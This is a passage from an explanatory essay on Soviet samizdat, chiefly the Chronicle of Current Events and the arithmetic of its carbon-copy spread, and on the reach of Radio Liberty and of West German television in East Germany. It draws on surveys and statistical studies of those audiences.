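Samizdat typists put a stack of thin paper into the typewriter, with carbon paper between the sheets. Each keystroke marked every sheet, though the lower ones came out fainter. Ann Komaromi, a literary scholar who has catalogued samizdat periodicals, told Alfaro in an interview that onionskin paper, when people could get it, let a typist make several copies at once and was easy to hide. The Chronicle's editors and their assistants made one top copy and five carbons, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, a page on a website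 that publishes English translations of the bulletin. They gave each copy to somebody they trusted, who was supposed to type out six more. If everybody had done so, 6 copies would have become 36 and then 216.

In practice, some readers were too busy or too frightened to retype the text, and the police seized some copies. If each typing yields *m* copies, a share *s* of them escape seizure, and a share *r* of the people who receive those copies retype the text, then one typing leads on average to *m* × *s* × *r* further typings. If this number is above 1, each round of typing is larger than the last, but if it is below 1, the rounds shrink until copying stops.

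In an invented example, each typing of a text yields six copies, 80% of them escape the police, and one in four recipients retypes the text. Each typing then leads to an average of 6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.2 more. Starting from one typing, readers would have made about 190 copies after ten more rounds and 1,350 after twenty, including those the police seized. If only 60% escape, each typing leads to an average of 0.9 more. Each round is then a tenth smaller than the one before, and the total approaches ten times the first run, or 60 copies. The police could therefore stop the text from spreading by raising the share they seize from 20% to 40%, even though most copies would still escape.

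The number of copies per typing matters just as much. The songwriter Alexander Galich wrote of an East German typewriter, "An Erika will make four copies." If 80% of copies escape, making four instead of six lowers the product from 1.2 to 0.8, and the text dies out. According to the website's *About* (2026) page, Alexander Podrabinek, who made samizdat himself, pointed out that people regularly got six copies from an Erika. Long texts were probably at a disadvantage too, since fewer people would spend several nights typing one. The Chronicle grew from 51 pages in one 1972 issue to 182 in one 1978 issue.

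Even when the product is 1.2, a text that starts from a single typing dies out about 63% of the time, because the first few recipients may all lose their copies or decide not to type. If the first six recipients can be relied on to retype it, the risk falls to about 6%, so it made sense to choose them carefully. The real risk was higher than these figures because one wave of arrests could break several chains at once.

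The police could not stop typing by seizing one machine, but typing was slow, so some people tried faster methods. Unofficial Baptist groups built their own printing presses, which the authorities regularly found and confiscated, and other people photographed typescripts, which produced bulky copies (Komaromi 2012, *Samizdat and Soviet Dissident Publics*). In 1971 Aleksandr Bolonkin, who edited a samizdat journal, proposed a secret network that would print thick journals and sell them to subscribers, but surveillance and repression prevented it (Parisi 2015, *Samizdat. Between Practices and Representations*).

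Retyping also let every reader change the text. Leon Uris's long novel *Exodus*, about the founding of Israel, circulated in several Russian versions, some cut to a fraction of its length. Readers were stricter about Russian literature, and when the state published a censored edition of Mikhail Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita*, they restored the missing passages.

### From poems to politics

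Russians had been passing around unpublished manuscripts since at least the nineteenth century. Before samizdat had a name, Soviet readers were copying out poems by Anna Akhmatova, Osip Mandelstam and others that the state would not print, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat*. Samizdat became political largely through court cases. In 1964 the authorities tried the young poet Joseph Brodsky for "social parasitism". Frida Vigdorova secretly took notes at the trial, and readers copied them and passed them on.

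In 1965 the police arrested two writers, Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, for publishing satirical works abroad. Bukovsky wanted people to gather on Moscow's Pushkin Square and demand an open trial. He distributed an appeal through the same hand-to-hand networks that had carried the poems of Mandelstam and Boris Pasternak, as Komaromi (2015) recounts in *Literary Samizdat and Samizdat Publics*. People in these networks had already learned from sharing poems whom they could trust. The demonstration took place on 5 December.

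People who documented one trial were then tried themselves. Alexander Ginzburg compiled a "White Book" of documents on the Sinyavsky–Daniel case, and in January 1968 a Moscow court sent him and the poet Yury Galanskov to a labour camp. According to Corti's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*, at least 700 people signed petitions for them and their two co-defendants. The petitions showed readers that other people were willing to object openly, giving their names and professions. They also gave the authorities a list of signatories, many of whom lost their jobs or university places.

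In December 1970 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported to the party leadership that samizdat had been mostly fiction five years earlier, but that more than 400 studies and articles on economics, politics and philosophy had appeared since 1965 (*KGB report about samizdat*, translated on the Chronicle's website, 2014). Andropov was asking for action and had some reason to exaggerate, but the Chronicle's own editor had described the same change two years before. In *Samizdat* (1968), a survey in the fifth issue, she wrote that the year had brought no major new prose work but a steady flow of open letters, speeches and news, so that samizdat was taking on "the functions of a newspaper".

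### Published over there

Some writers sent banned manuscripts abroad, where foreign or émigré publishers printed them, and travellers carried copies back into the Soviet Union. Russians called this tamizdat, from *tam*, meaning "there". Émigré presses in Paris, Frankfurt and New York specialised in it, and the CIA secretly paid for a programme that distributed books in Eastern Europe. A printed book was easier to read than a fifth carbon copy, and its text was the same in every copy.

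Before a text could be published abroad, somebody there had to believe it was real. In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. A *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow refused a copy, thinking it was a forgery and a provocation. The dissident Andrei Amalrik gave one to a Dutch correspondent, Karel van het Reve, whose Amsterdam newspaper published it that July. The *New York Times* printed it only after that. Foreign journalists often could not judge a typescript by the person who handed it to them, as Amalrik's friends could.

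### A newspaper without an address

The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya edited the Chronicle's first issues anonymously. The title page of the first issue, dated 30 April 1968, carried Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which proclaims the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Most of the issue concerned the trial of Ginzburg and Galanskov. The historian Roy Medvedev was already circulating a *Political Diary* with political news and internal party documents, but the Chronicle was the first unofficial Soviet periodical entirely about human rights violations, according to Kornadut (2025).

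Later issues of the Chronicle had regular sections on trials, camps, psychiatric hospitals, religious persecution and new samizdat. They also covered groups such as the Crimean Tatars, whom the government had deported from their homeland in 1944 and would not allow to return. The 1975 issues included a list of the political prisoners in Vladimir prison and an account of torture in Georgia.

The editors wrote the Chronicle in a deliberately flat style. Aleksandr Cherkasov, of the Russian human rights group Memorial, told RFE/RL in *Russia* (2008) that there were "almost no assessments there, just facts", and that dissidents did not want to start resembling the people who persecuted them. Several contributors were natural scientists, including an astrophysicist. The style probably helped readers to believe the Chronicle, whereas Radio Free Europe's shrill tone had put many Hungarians off. It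 may also have helped legally, because Soviet law punished people for spreading "knowingly untrue" statements that defamed the system, and a careless exaggeration could help a prosecutor.

Unlike an ordinary newspaper, the Chronicle could not safely print its editors' names or an address where readers could send news. In *Human Rights Year continues* (1968), a notice in the fifth issue, Gorbanevskaya told readers to give any information to the person who had given them their copy. That person would pass it to their own supplier, and so on back to the editors. She warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, "or else you will be taken for a police informer".

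An engineer in Kharkov who saw the police search a neighbour's flat might tell the colleague who had lent her the Chronicle. He might tell a cousin, who would tell a friend in Moscow who knew one of the editors' typists. If the KGB questioned the engineer, she could name her colleague and anyone to whom she had passed a copy, but not the editors. She also had a reason to believe what she read, because the person who gave it to her was risking prison by doing so. But her colleague could vouch only for his cousin, and a report that had passed through four people might have picked up mistakes. The editors tried to confirm each report before using it and asked readers to avoid errors when retyping an issue.

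The Chronicle's editors also corrected themselves in public. *Reports in the Soviet Press* (1970), in issue 16, admitted to "certain inaccuracies" about a man named Eruand Lalayants, and the editors seem to have corrected that correction in issue 18. Issue 8 had mentioned a biologist, known for his recordings of birdsong, who asked colleagues to remember Stalin's repressions before judging two members of their institute. *Addition to a previous issue* (1969) reported that he had been a "secret collaborator" from 1948. Readers could not check most reports from distant labour camps, but a reader who knew a case at first hand could see whether the Chronicle had got it right and, if not, whether the editors later said so. By 1976 Amnesty International was calling the bulletin "authentic and reliable" in its edition of *A Chronicle of Current Events*.

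Some editors preferred to work openly. Vladimir Osipov put his name on the front page of the first nine issues of his journal *Veche*, from 1971 to 1974, and the police arrested him in 1974. Delivery by friends also seems to have offered some protection against fakes. In the late 1980s, people in Moscow received forged issues of an unofficial newspaper, *Ekspress khronika*, that looked authentic but came by post rather than from a friend.

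The chain protected readers better than it protected the editors. In a memo of 11 June 1968, six weeks after the date on the first issue, Andropov named Gorbanevskaya and two other dissidents, Pavel Litvinov and Pyotr Yakir, as the people preparing and distributing it. The memo is in the Bukovsky Archives' *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016).

### The tactic of hostages

Gorbanevskaya joined a small demonstration on Red Square on 25 August 1968 against the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. KGB men beat and detained the protesters within minutes. The authorities let her go at first, perhaps because she had two small children, but arrested her in December 1969 and later confined her in a psychiatric prison hospital in Kazan. Others took over the Chronicle and kept publishing it about every two months.

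In June 1972 the KGB arrested Yakir and another contributor, Viktor Krasin. Martin Dewhirst, a Glasgow lecturer who helped prepare the Chronicle for Radio Liberty, told Roland Elliott Brown in *Underground News in the USSR* (2017) that interrogators threatened both men with death and that both broke down. The KGB also warned that it would respond to each new issue by arresting people it suspected of having worked on that issue or earlier ones.

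This threat was aimed at the Chronicle's editors, whereas seizing copies only slows a text's spread. It worked even on editors who were ready to go to prison, because they now had to consider that somebody else might go instead. The Chronicle stopped after issue 27, in 1972.

The *Chronicle* returned in May 1974, when three of its editors, Sergei Kovalyov, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich, held a press conference for foreign journalists, named themselves as its distributors and handed out issues 28 to 30. *To readers of the "Chronicle"* (1972), which opened issue 28 and bore the date on which it should have appeared, explained that silence would help a "tactic of hostages", even if only passively. By coming forward, the three gave up whatever protection anonymity still offered them, but probably made it harder for the KGB to justify arresting others on suspicion.

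*Dissident Newsletter Defies Soviet Police* (The Baltimore Sun, 1974) reports that Issue 31, the fourth in two weeks, was in circulation by 22 May. The issue had 27 typed pages on the Crimean Tatars' efforts to go home, including a delegation of 13 who had taken a petition to Moscow the previous December. People had evidently gone on collecting news while no issues were appearing, which suggests that the chain of informants had survived.

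The KGB arrested Kovalyov later that year, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. Khodorovich left the country under pressure in 1977, and Velikanova went to a camp after her arrest in 1979. The Chronicle still lasted eight years after its return, because there was usually somebody willing to take over. But the KGB could stop an issue without frightening off every possible editor. In 1980 it confiscated issue 59 when the editors had almost finished it, and in November 1983 it arrested Yury Shikhanovich, who had prepared issue 65. That issue never circulated, and nobody produced another.

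### Reading samizdat on the air

For several years, samizdat texts had been reaching the language services of Radio Liberty, the American station in Munich, more or less at random. In 1968 the station brought them together in one collection and set up a small unit under Peter Dornan to prepare them for broadcasting. Corti, who edited samizdat there, says the unit had processed 3,000 documents by the end of 1971 and more than 6,500 by the time it closed in 1992.

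Most texts arrived as photocopies. Émigrés, Amnesty International and Western scholars sent them in, and American and Canadian diplomats helped to get the Chronicle out of Moscow. A few texts were originals, including secret recordings of trials and pages of tiny handwriting on cigarette paper. Dornan insisted on checking names, facts and quotations before the station used a document. His staff checked them against a huge collection of Soviet newspapers and transcripts of Soviet broadcasts, and he kept a card index that linked investigators, judges and camp guards to their victims. If an anonymous typescript named the judge in a provincial trial, for example, the staff might find that judge in the local paper. After checking a document, they numbered it, retyped it and added notes.

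In the autumn of 1968 the station launched *Letters and Documents*, a programme that broadcast samizdat texts in full. It was already broadcasting full readings of banned literary works from tamizdat editions, and other samizdat programmes followed. Dewhirst says that each new issue of the Chronicle "immediately jumped to the top of the queue", although there was always a backlog. The station devoted an edition of *Letters and Documents* to issue 28 on 6 June 1974, only weeks after the Moscow press conference.

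A text on paper kept spreading only if there were enough typists at every stage. Radio could bring a mass audience to a text that would have died out after 60 copies, provided that one copy reached Munich. Listening was also safer than keeping a typescript. One Moscow teacher, who emigrated in 1975, said he had listened to foreign stations partly because samizdat "never seemed to get through" to him. Corti thinks that more Soviet citizens heard samizdat than read it. He gives no figures, but he is very likely right, since even modest estimates of the station's audience are far larger than the Chronicle's readership.

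Samizdat also helped Radio Liberty, a foreign station with little access to events inside the country and an émigré staff whom Soviet newspapers dismissed as traitors in American pay. A letter signed by a Soviet citizen who was about to go to prison for it was harder to dismiss. The Soviet press responded by alleging that the station wrote samizdat itself, and a 1985 book from the official Novosti agency suggested stamping much of it "Made in RL". A Soviet magazine attributed one political programme to the station, but an Amsterdam foundation had already published it, and some of its authors were living in the Soviet Union at the time.

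Accounts differ on whether the station also went looking for texts. The historian Friederike Kind-Kovács describes an organised system, with agents on both sides of the Iron Curtain, that smuggled texts out and broadcast them back. Corti rejects this completely and says the samizdat unit never tried to obtain anything directly from the Soviet Union. He is defending his old colleagues, but the scarcity of originals in the collection fits his account. However, he can speak with authority only about his own unit, and Kind-Kovács was writing about the American stations in general.

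Broadcasting could not make up for the Chronicle's delays. According to the website's history of the bulletin, issue 62 was dated July 1981 but did not come out in Moscow until the following February. By contrast, reports of a Polish strike had often gone from the factory to the radio in less than a day. People could learn from the Chronicle what their government was like and who was resisting it, but it usually arrived too late for them to join in.

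### Who read it

Estimates of samizdat's readership differ by a factor of thousands. Parisi cites two Russian sociologists, Boris Dubin and Lev Gudkov, who estimated that 2% to 5% of the population had dealings with samizdat, or 5 to 12.5 million people in a country of about 250 million. But she also cites Aleksandr Daniel, who calculated that no more than a thousand people followed the Chronicle, the most popular samizdat periodical.

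Both figures could be right. The larger one presumably includes people who once borrowed a typed novel or copied out a poem, while the smaller one covers regular readers of a single bulletin. A thousand readers also fits what is known about how the Chronicle was copied. If it went through three full rounds of typing and five people read each of the 216 copies from the last round, those copies would have reached about 1,080 readers. Five readers per copy is a guess, and nobody counted the copies.

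Corti writes that samizdat on paper circulated almost entirely among the intelligentsia of Moscow and other large cities. By 1970 the KGB had identified about 300 people as producers and named six main centres of distribution, all major cities. Even when its coverage was widest, the Chronicle carried little from Latvia or Azerbaijan, and its only regular reports from Central Asia were about exiled Crimean Tatars. Parisi thinks dissidents and Western experts together created a heroic story about samizdat bringing democracy, a story that persists even though the evidence no longer supports it.

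Some samizdat authors made a similar complaint at the time. In 1982 the mathematician Abram Fet circulated an anonymous history of Solidarity in which he accused Soviet dissidents of "legalistic squabbling" with a state that had no intention of obeying its own laws. *Varianty*, another samizdat journal, urged dissidents to turn to ordinary workers with concrete social programmes. Some workers would probably have been receptive. One samizdat report described strikes in 1981 and 1982 at a bus factory in Pavlovo, where workers at secret meetings passed round the slogan that if the management raised their production norms, "we'll do the same as in Poland". But no Soviet equivalent of KOR's leaflet on how to run a strike circulated in anything like the same numbers.

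In *Soviet Samizdat*, Komaromi (2022) challenges the view that dissidence was confined to an elite and had little effect. She argues that samizdat let people imagine themselves as part of a community, most of whose members they had never met. Her catalogue lists more than 300 periodicals from 1956 to 1986, including journals for Baptists, Jews, feminists, jazz lovers and rock fans. In a review of the book, Martin (2022) points out that scholars had relied on Radio Liberty's collection, which favoured politics and religion, and so had overlooked many of these periodicals.

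The catalogue is good evidence that samizdat extended beyond a circle of Moscow intellectuals. It is weaker evidence of how many people read samizdat, because it counts titles and not readers. One journal, *Nomer*, had only a single copy of each issue, and its makers invited their friends to write and paint in it. Imagining a community of readers also doesn't establish how many of them would join a protest in a public square.

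Still, a reader of samizdat learned more about other people than a solitary radio listener did. Her copy proved that somebody had typed it and that a friend had read it. In the Chronicle, she could also read about Tatars, Baptists and Lithuanian Catholics who were in trouble for similar reasons, and they could read about one another. According to The Baltimore Sun, the KGB went after the Chronicle because it believed that the Chronicle, more than anything else, held these groups together. Although the KGB tended to see organisation everywhere, it may have been close to right in this case, since some of the groups later started their own bulletins. Lithuanian Catholics, who could also rely on church networks, founded one in 1971 and kept it going until 1989, six years after the arrest that ended the Chronicle in Moscow.

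## Radio Liberty and its Soviet listeners

By the late 1980s Radio Liberty, the Munich station that read samizdat on the air, was broadcasting to the Soviet Union in Russian and eleven other languages. Soviet transmitters jammed it from its first day in 1953 until November 1988, and for most of that time its staff could not visit their listeners. The Soviet authorities would have regarded a Western poll about foreign radio almost as espionage, so the station looked for listeners to survey outside the Soviet Union.

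### Interviewing people away from home

R. Eugene Parta, who directed the station's audience research from Paris for many years, describes the work in his memoir, *Under the Radar* (2022). Between 1972 and 1990, independent research institutes interviewed some 51,000 Soviet travellers in the West for the station. The interviewers, some of them émigrés, went to places that Soviet travellers visited. In Hamburg, one of Parta's colleagues found ten Polish-run shops near the port that catered to Soviet visitors. Interviewers usually kept the questionnaire out of sight to avoid alarming people, as CEU Review of Books' *An Insider's View of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* notes, and worked their questions into casual conversation. They approached delicate subjects indirectly. To learn about religion, for example, they asked whether the traveller had any religious relatives or close friends.

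The Soviet citizens allowed to travel abroad were more likely than others to be male, urban, educated, middle-aged and members of the Communist Party. A computer program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adjusted the results for these differences. In a hypothetical case where 20% of men and 8% of women listen, and three-quarters of the travellers are men, the raw figure is 17%. The adjusted figure for a population with equal numbers of men and women is 14%. The correction works only if the women who travelled listened about as much as the women who stayed at home.

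Officials had screened the travellers for loyalty, and no program could correct for this, as Parta (2007) admits in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. Those who passed might not want to admit to listening to Radio Liberty, which would make the audience estimates too low. But travellers were probably also more interested in politics than most people, which would make the estimates too high. The station also had a reason to welcome high estimates. Parta recalls that evidence of a sizeable audience helped it survive several attacks from officials and members of Congress in Washington.

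The best check on these estimates is a survey by the Institute of Sociology of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which questioned 6,365 people in six major cities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It found that 27% listened to Western radio at least once a week, while Parta's unit, SAAOR, put the figure at 20% to 26% for 1979 to 1981. Parta calls the two very close in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute*. They are less close than they look, because the Soviet survey covered only cities, whereas Parta's estimate covered the whole country, including villages, where fewer people listened. His figure for cities alone would presumably have been above 27%. Perhaps the travellers his unit interviewed listened more than their neighbours at home, or some people hid their listening from a Soviet institute.

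The Soviet researchers also found far more occasional listeners, another 35% of city dwellers. Many were young people who wanted music, and young people seldom got permission to travel. About 69% of listeners in the Soviet survey gave music and entertainment as a reason for tuning in, compared with about 20% of the travellers, so the traveller interviews probably make the audience look more serious than it was. Still, 45% of the Soviet sample wanted news and information.

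After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian institutes could ask people directly whether they had ever listened to Western stations. From their answers, Parta (2007) concludes in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that these stations reached 30% to 40% of adults at some point during the Cold War. Some of these people may have started listening only in the Cold War's last years, when doing so was safe. But three sets of surveys with different weaknesses all indicate an audience of tens of millions.

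### Who listened, and whom they told

Radio Liberty's typical listener was an educated man living in a city. In 1985 the station reached about 17% of men and 6% of women each week, according to Parta's *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* (2007). It also reached 17% of people with at least a secondary education, about twice the rate among people with less education.

Communist Party members listened to Western radio about as much as other people did. Parta's unit added together the percentages who used it for national and international news, and got a score of 59 for members and 61 for non-members. Officials had good reason to want accurate news, since they based decisions on it. But Parta (2007), in *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment*, found that Party members were much less likely than others to discuss what they had heard. A factory manager and his colleagues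 could thus all learn about a shortage or a strike from Radio Liberty in Munich, each assuming that the others knew nothing about it.

Outside the Party, foreign news spread well beyond the people who heard it on the radio. Those who listened to Western stations also tended to get much of their news by word of mouth. The link was strongest among people whom Parta's unit classed as "liberals" because they supported civil liberties such as free speech and the right to emigrate. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, 79% of them listened to foreign radio, compared with 40% of "moderates" and 10% of "hardliners". People who passed on a forbidden broadcast presumably chose friends they trusted, many of whom probably shared their views. A circle of friends could therefore gain shared knowledge from the news without learning much about what strangers thought.

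### When the jamming stopped

The Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987, the Voice of America and Deutsche Welle that May, and Radio Liberty on 22 November 1988. Radio Liberty's weekly audience then rose from 10% of adults in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, or about 35 million people. The audience grew most in Moscow and Leningrad, where the jamming had been heaviest, which strongly suggests that the end of jamming caused much of the increase. The unusually dramatic politics of 1989 might also have attracted listeners.

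Most of the station's gains came from the audiences of other Western broadcasters, however, and the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly. Under jamming, people had often settled for whichever station they could hear. In 1986, two-thirds of Radio Liberty's weekly listeners among educated city dwellers, its main audience, also heard another Western station in the same week, but by 1989 fewer than half did.

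After the authorities resumed jamming the other three stations in August 1980, about half of the listeners whom Parta's unit questioned said they tuned in less often. They also listened for shorter periods. By 1984, as many people as before heard a Western station at least once a week, but they heard fewer programmes. A listener could still learn that something had happened but might miss a later explanation or correction. Some escaped the worst of the noise by listening at a dacha, or country cottage, beyond the range of the city jammers.

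### The airliner

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Western stations covered the story in detail, but for nearly a week the Soviet media made only cryptic references to a foreign plane that had violated the border. On 7 September they admitted what had happened, then began a campaign accusing the United States of a deliberate provocation.

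Parta's unit quickly sent its interviewers extra questions and collected 274 responses over the next two months. Among travellers who did not listen to Western radio, 80% accepted the official version, compared with 18% of listeners. Just over half of the listeners believed the Western account, and another 30% did not know which to believe. Johnson and Parta (2008) also report in *Cold War International Broadcasting* that 70% of non-listeners approved of the Soviet Union's actions, compared with 22% of listeners. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample.

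One explanation is that the radio changed people's minds. Its listeners could hear about the dead passengers for a week before their government offered an account, which by then looked like an excuse. Many non-listeners may have heard only one version, which is easier to accept when there is no other to compare it with. The other explanation is that people who already distrusted the government chose to listen. They would have doubted the official story anyway, and the radio would have done little more than supply the details.

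Parta's political groups give a rough idea of how much such sorting could explain. Liberals made up 13% of urban adults but a third of the foreign radio audience, which implies that about 31% of urban adults listened. If the radio had influenced nobody, and every liberal and moderate had rejected the official story while everyone else accepted it, about 29% of listeners and 71% of non-listeners would have accepted it, a gap of 42 percentage points. The real gap was 62 points, even though these assumptions favoured the sorting explanation. But the groups are crude, based on only five questions about civil liberties. Moderates who distrusted Soviet news were probably more likely to tune in than moderates who trusted it, which would widen the gap even if the radio changed nobody's mind.

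Another survey suggests that listeners did not simply reject whatever their government told them. Between July 1982 and December 1983, interviewers asked 2,983 travellers whether the danger of nuclear war had grown. Among both listeners and non-listeners, 56% said that it had. The most common reason people gave was aggressive Western policy, and the two groups gave roughly the same answers. If listeners had just been the people most hostile to the Soviet government, they should have been less willing to blame the West. The radio probably influenced what some people believed about the airliner, where it had specific facts to offer, but the survey cannot show how many.

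Parta himself warns, in *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007), that high correlations are "not proof of causality". He thinks it entirely possible that before the late 1980s the broadcasts did little more than reinforce the views of liberals who were already critical. He expects a larger effect on moderates, who might not have begun to question official accounts without an alternative. This is plausible, because moderates had more room to change their minds, but it is his interpretation, and the interviews did not measure it.

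### Making Soviet news faster

Foreign radio could also affect people who never tuned in, by forcing the Soviet media to compete. A censor can safely leave a disaster out of the news if nobody can hear about it from abroad. But once millions may have heard about it, those who have will realize from the silence that their own media are hiding something, so the censor has a reason to release at least part of the truth.

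Soviet officials understood this by the mid-1960s. In July 1965 the Party journal *Kommunist* warned that "bourgeois propagandists" were using foreign radio to spread alien views, and other articles followed, urging the Soviet media to improve their news. In 1964 the state had founded Mayak, a radio station with more news and better music, partly as an alternative to the foreign stations. It also used Mayak's signal to jam them. A more modern television news programme, *Vremya*, followed in 1968. In a 1975 book that Parta quotes, the American researcher Maury Lisann estimated from Soviet publications that 30% to 50% of the population considered the Soviet media's response to foreign broadcasts inadequate.

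Despite competition from Western radio, the Soviet media were still slow to report especially bad news. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, they were silent for two full days. In a survey that Johnson and Parta cite, 36% of Soviet respondents had first heard of the disaster from Western radio and 28% from Soviet television. The delay was still shorter than the week that passed before the Soviet Union admitted shooting down the airliner. By then Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in 1985, was also beginning to relax censorship under the policy of glasnost, or openness.

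As the Soviet media became livelier, Western stations lost listeners. Their combined weekly audience fell from 25.6% of adults in 1985 to 18.9% in 1986, although the jamming had not changed. Radio Liberty's samizdat programmes also lost some of their appeal. About six in ten of the station's listeners chose them in 1975, but that share had halved by 1986, when Soviet newspapers were starting to print material that could previously appear only in samizdat. In 1987 Soviet television introduced more live programming, a breakfast show and a less formal late-night news programme for younger viewers.

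Parta counts foreign radio as only one of several causes of these reforms. Television was also becoming livelier in many countries, and Gorbachev wanted a more open press for his own reasons. Faster news was not always more honest. According to the notes to Parta (2007), *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, advised broadcasters in 1986 to cover Western technological achievements but to point out how little these meant to ordinary workers. Still, because other people owned shortwave radios, Soviet viewers who had never owned one probably learned more, and sooner.

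### An election and a coup

In June 1991, Boris Yeltsin, who had left the Communist Party the year before, won Russia's first presidential election with about 57% of the vote. In his 2016 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*, the economist Javier Garcia-Arenas studied whether Radio Liberty had helped Yeltsin. Comparing the votes of listeners and non-listeners would have had the same problem as the airliner survey, because people who already supported Yeltsin may have been more likely to listen.

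Garcia-Arenas instead used NASA's measurements of changes in the ionosphere to estimate how easily people in each electoral district could receive Radio Liberty, much as the study of the BBC in wartime Italy had. Yeltsin did better and the Communists did worse in districts with better reception. Both effects were statistically significant. Survey evidence also supported them, as did placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

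This is better evidence that the radio changed political behaviour than anything in the traveller interviews. But a statistically significant effect is one that chance is unlikely to explain, and it can still be small. Yeltsin would have had to lose more than seven percentage points of the vote to fall short of a majority. The ionosphere also varies gradually across a country, as do other things that affect votes, such as distance from Moscow. The Italian researchers could follow the same town from month to month, whereas a single election mainly allows comparisons between districts. The vote also took place more than two years after jamming ended, when people could legally support an opposition candidate, so the result does not show what the same broadcasts achieved in 1975, when listeners had no such candidate to vote for.

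Two months after the election, on 19 August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, while Yeltsin led the resistance from the White House, the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Two Radio Liberty reporters were inside, on the 11th floor. According to Parta's *August 1991* (2007), they telephoned a steady stream of reports to Munich, which the station broadcast back to the whole country by shortwave, and Yeltsin's call for a general strike was on the air within minutes. Jacek Kuroń's news had followed much the same route from Warsaw, but in August 1991 nobody was jamming the signal. People also posted typed bulletins headed "Radio Liberty Informs" on walls around the barricades, where readers could see that others were reading them too.

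Three weeks later, a Moscow polling institute asked 1,000 Muscovites what they had listened to during the three days of the coup. Radio Liberty had reached 30% of them, the BBC 18% and the Voice of America 15%. In a telephone survey of 704 members of Moscow's political and intellectual elite, 43% had turned to Radio Liberty, including 70% of those who worked in the media and culture. Surveys elsewhere found that its Russian broadcasts had reached 24% of people in Kiev and 38% in Riga. By September it was clear who had won, so some people may have overstated how closely they had followed the winning side's news. Yeltsin certainly exaggerated when he said that almost every family in Russia now listened to the station.

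The strike call reached people who already had a leader, a building to defend and, in Moscow, a crowd to join. The broadcasts also depended on the telephone. The plotters evidently left at least one line from the White House working, whereas the Polish army had cut private lines on the first night of martial law.

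## West German television in East Germany

From the 1950s until Germany reunified in 1990, most East Germans could watch West German television at home. It brought them uncensored news in German, and they liked it much better than their own state television. Hills or distance kept the signal from reaching the area around Dresden in the south-east and part of the far north-east. Researchers have studied this case more closely than any other because access depended largely on where people lived, regardless of what they thought of the government. Radio Liberty's staff, by contrast, could not tell how far the station had changed its listeners' minds and how far it had attracted people who already distrusted the government.

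### The valley of the clueless

*Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) counts 25 of East Germany's 215 counties as having no usable West German television signal. Other East Germans called these areas the "valley of the clueless" and joked that ARD, the main West German channel, stood for *Außer Rügen und Dresden* ("except Rügen, a Baltic island, and Dresden"). In a survey of young people in the winter of 1988–89, 64% of those in the Dresden district never watched West German television, compared with 2% in seven other districts, where 65% watched every day.

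The East German government tried to stop people from watching Western television. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west, but the campaigns were so unpopular that the party soon dropped them. The government only ever forbade soldiers and police officers to watch. It jammed Western radio but did not jam television, because it feared a public outcry, according to Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017), in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*. By 1984, 40% of households were connected to shared aerials, which often carried Western channels, and some neighbours had pooled their money to buy one. Unlike people who listened to the radio alone, East Germans who had bought an aerial with their neighbours knew that the whole building could watch the same news.

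### The secret youth surveys

The Central Institute for Youth Research, an East German state body, ran several hundred surveys between 1966 and 1990, but for most of that time the authorities did not let its staff publish. Researchers gained access to the data after reunification. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) uses a survey of 3,564 people in eight districts that the institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Most were teenagers or young adults, because the institute could not survey anyone else. Its staff handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as a lecture class, and collected them in a sealed urn. About 35% of respondents said they were not convinced of the "Leninist/Marxist worldview", so many evidently felt safe enough to be critical.

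Viewers and non-viewers gave almost the same answers about the regime. This says little about the effect of watching, because people who disliked the regime may have gone to more trouble to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared everyone in the Dresden district, viewers or not, with everyone in the other seven districts. Some people in Dresden did manage to watch, so the difference in opinion between the two areas understates the effect of watching. To correct for this, they divided it by the difference in viewing:

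effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share who watched elsewhere − share who watched in Dresden)

About 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. If average support was 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching was 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points. This result applies only to people who would watch if they had a signal but not if they lived in Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller estimate that such people made up 62% of respondents.

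Kern and Hainmueller measured support by how far respondents agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 4. These were the statement about the Marxist worldview, one that the respondent felt closely attached to East Germany, and one that the state exercised power in ways consistent with the respondent's views. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other differences, they found that watching West German television raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points, as if one in every four or five viewers had moved up a step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". They describe the increase as 11% to 15%, which seems to count the lowest answer as zero. On the 1-to-4 scale it is about 7% to 9%. The effect was modest, but most scholars had expected West German television to reduce support.

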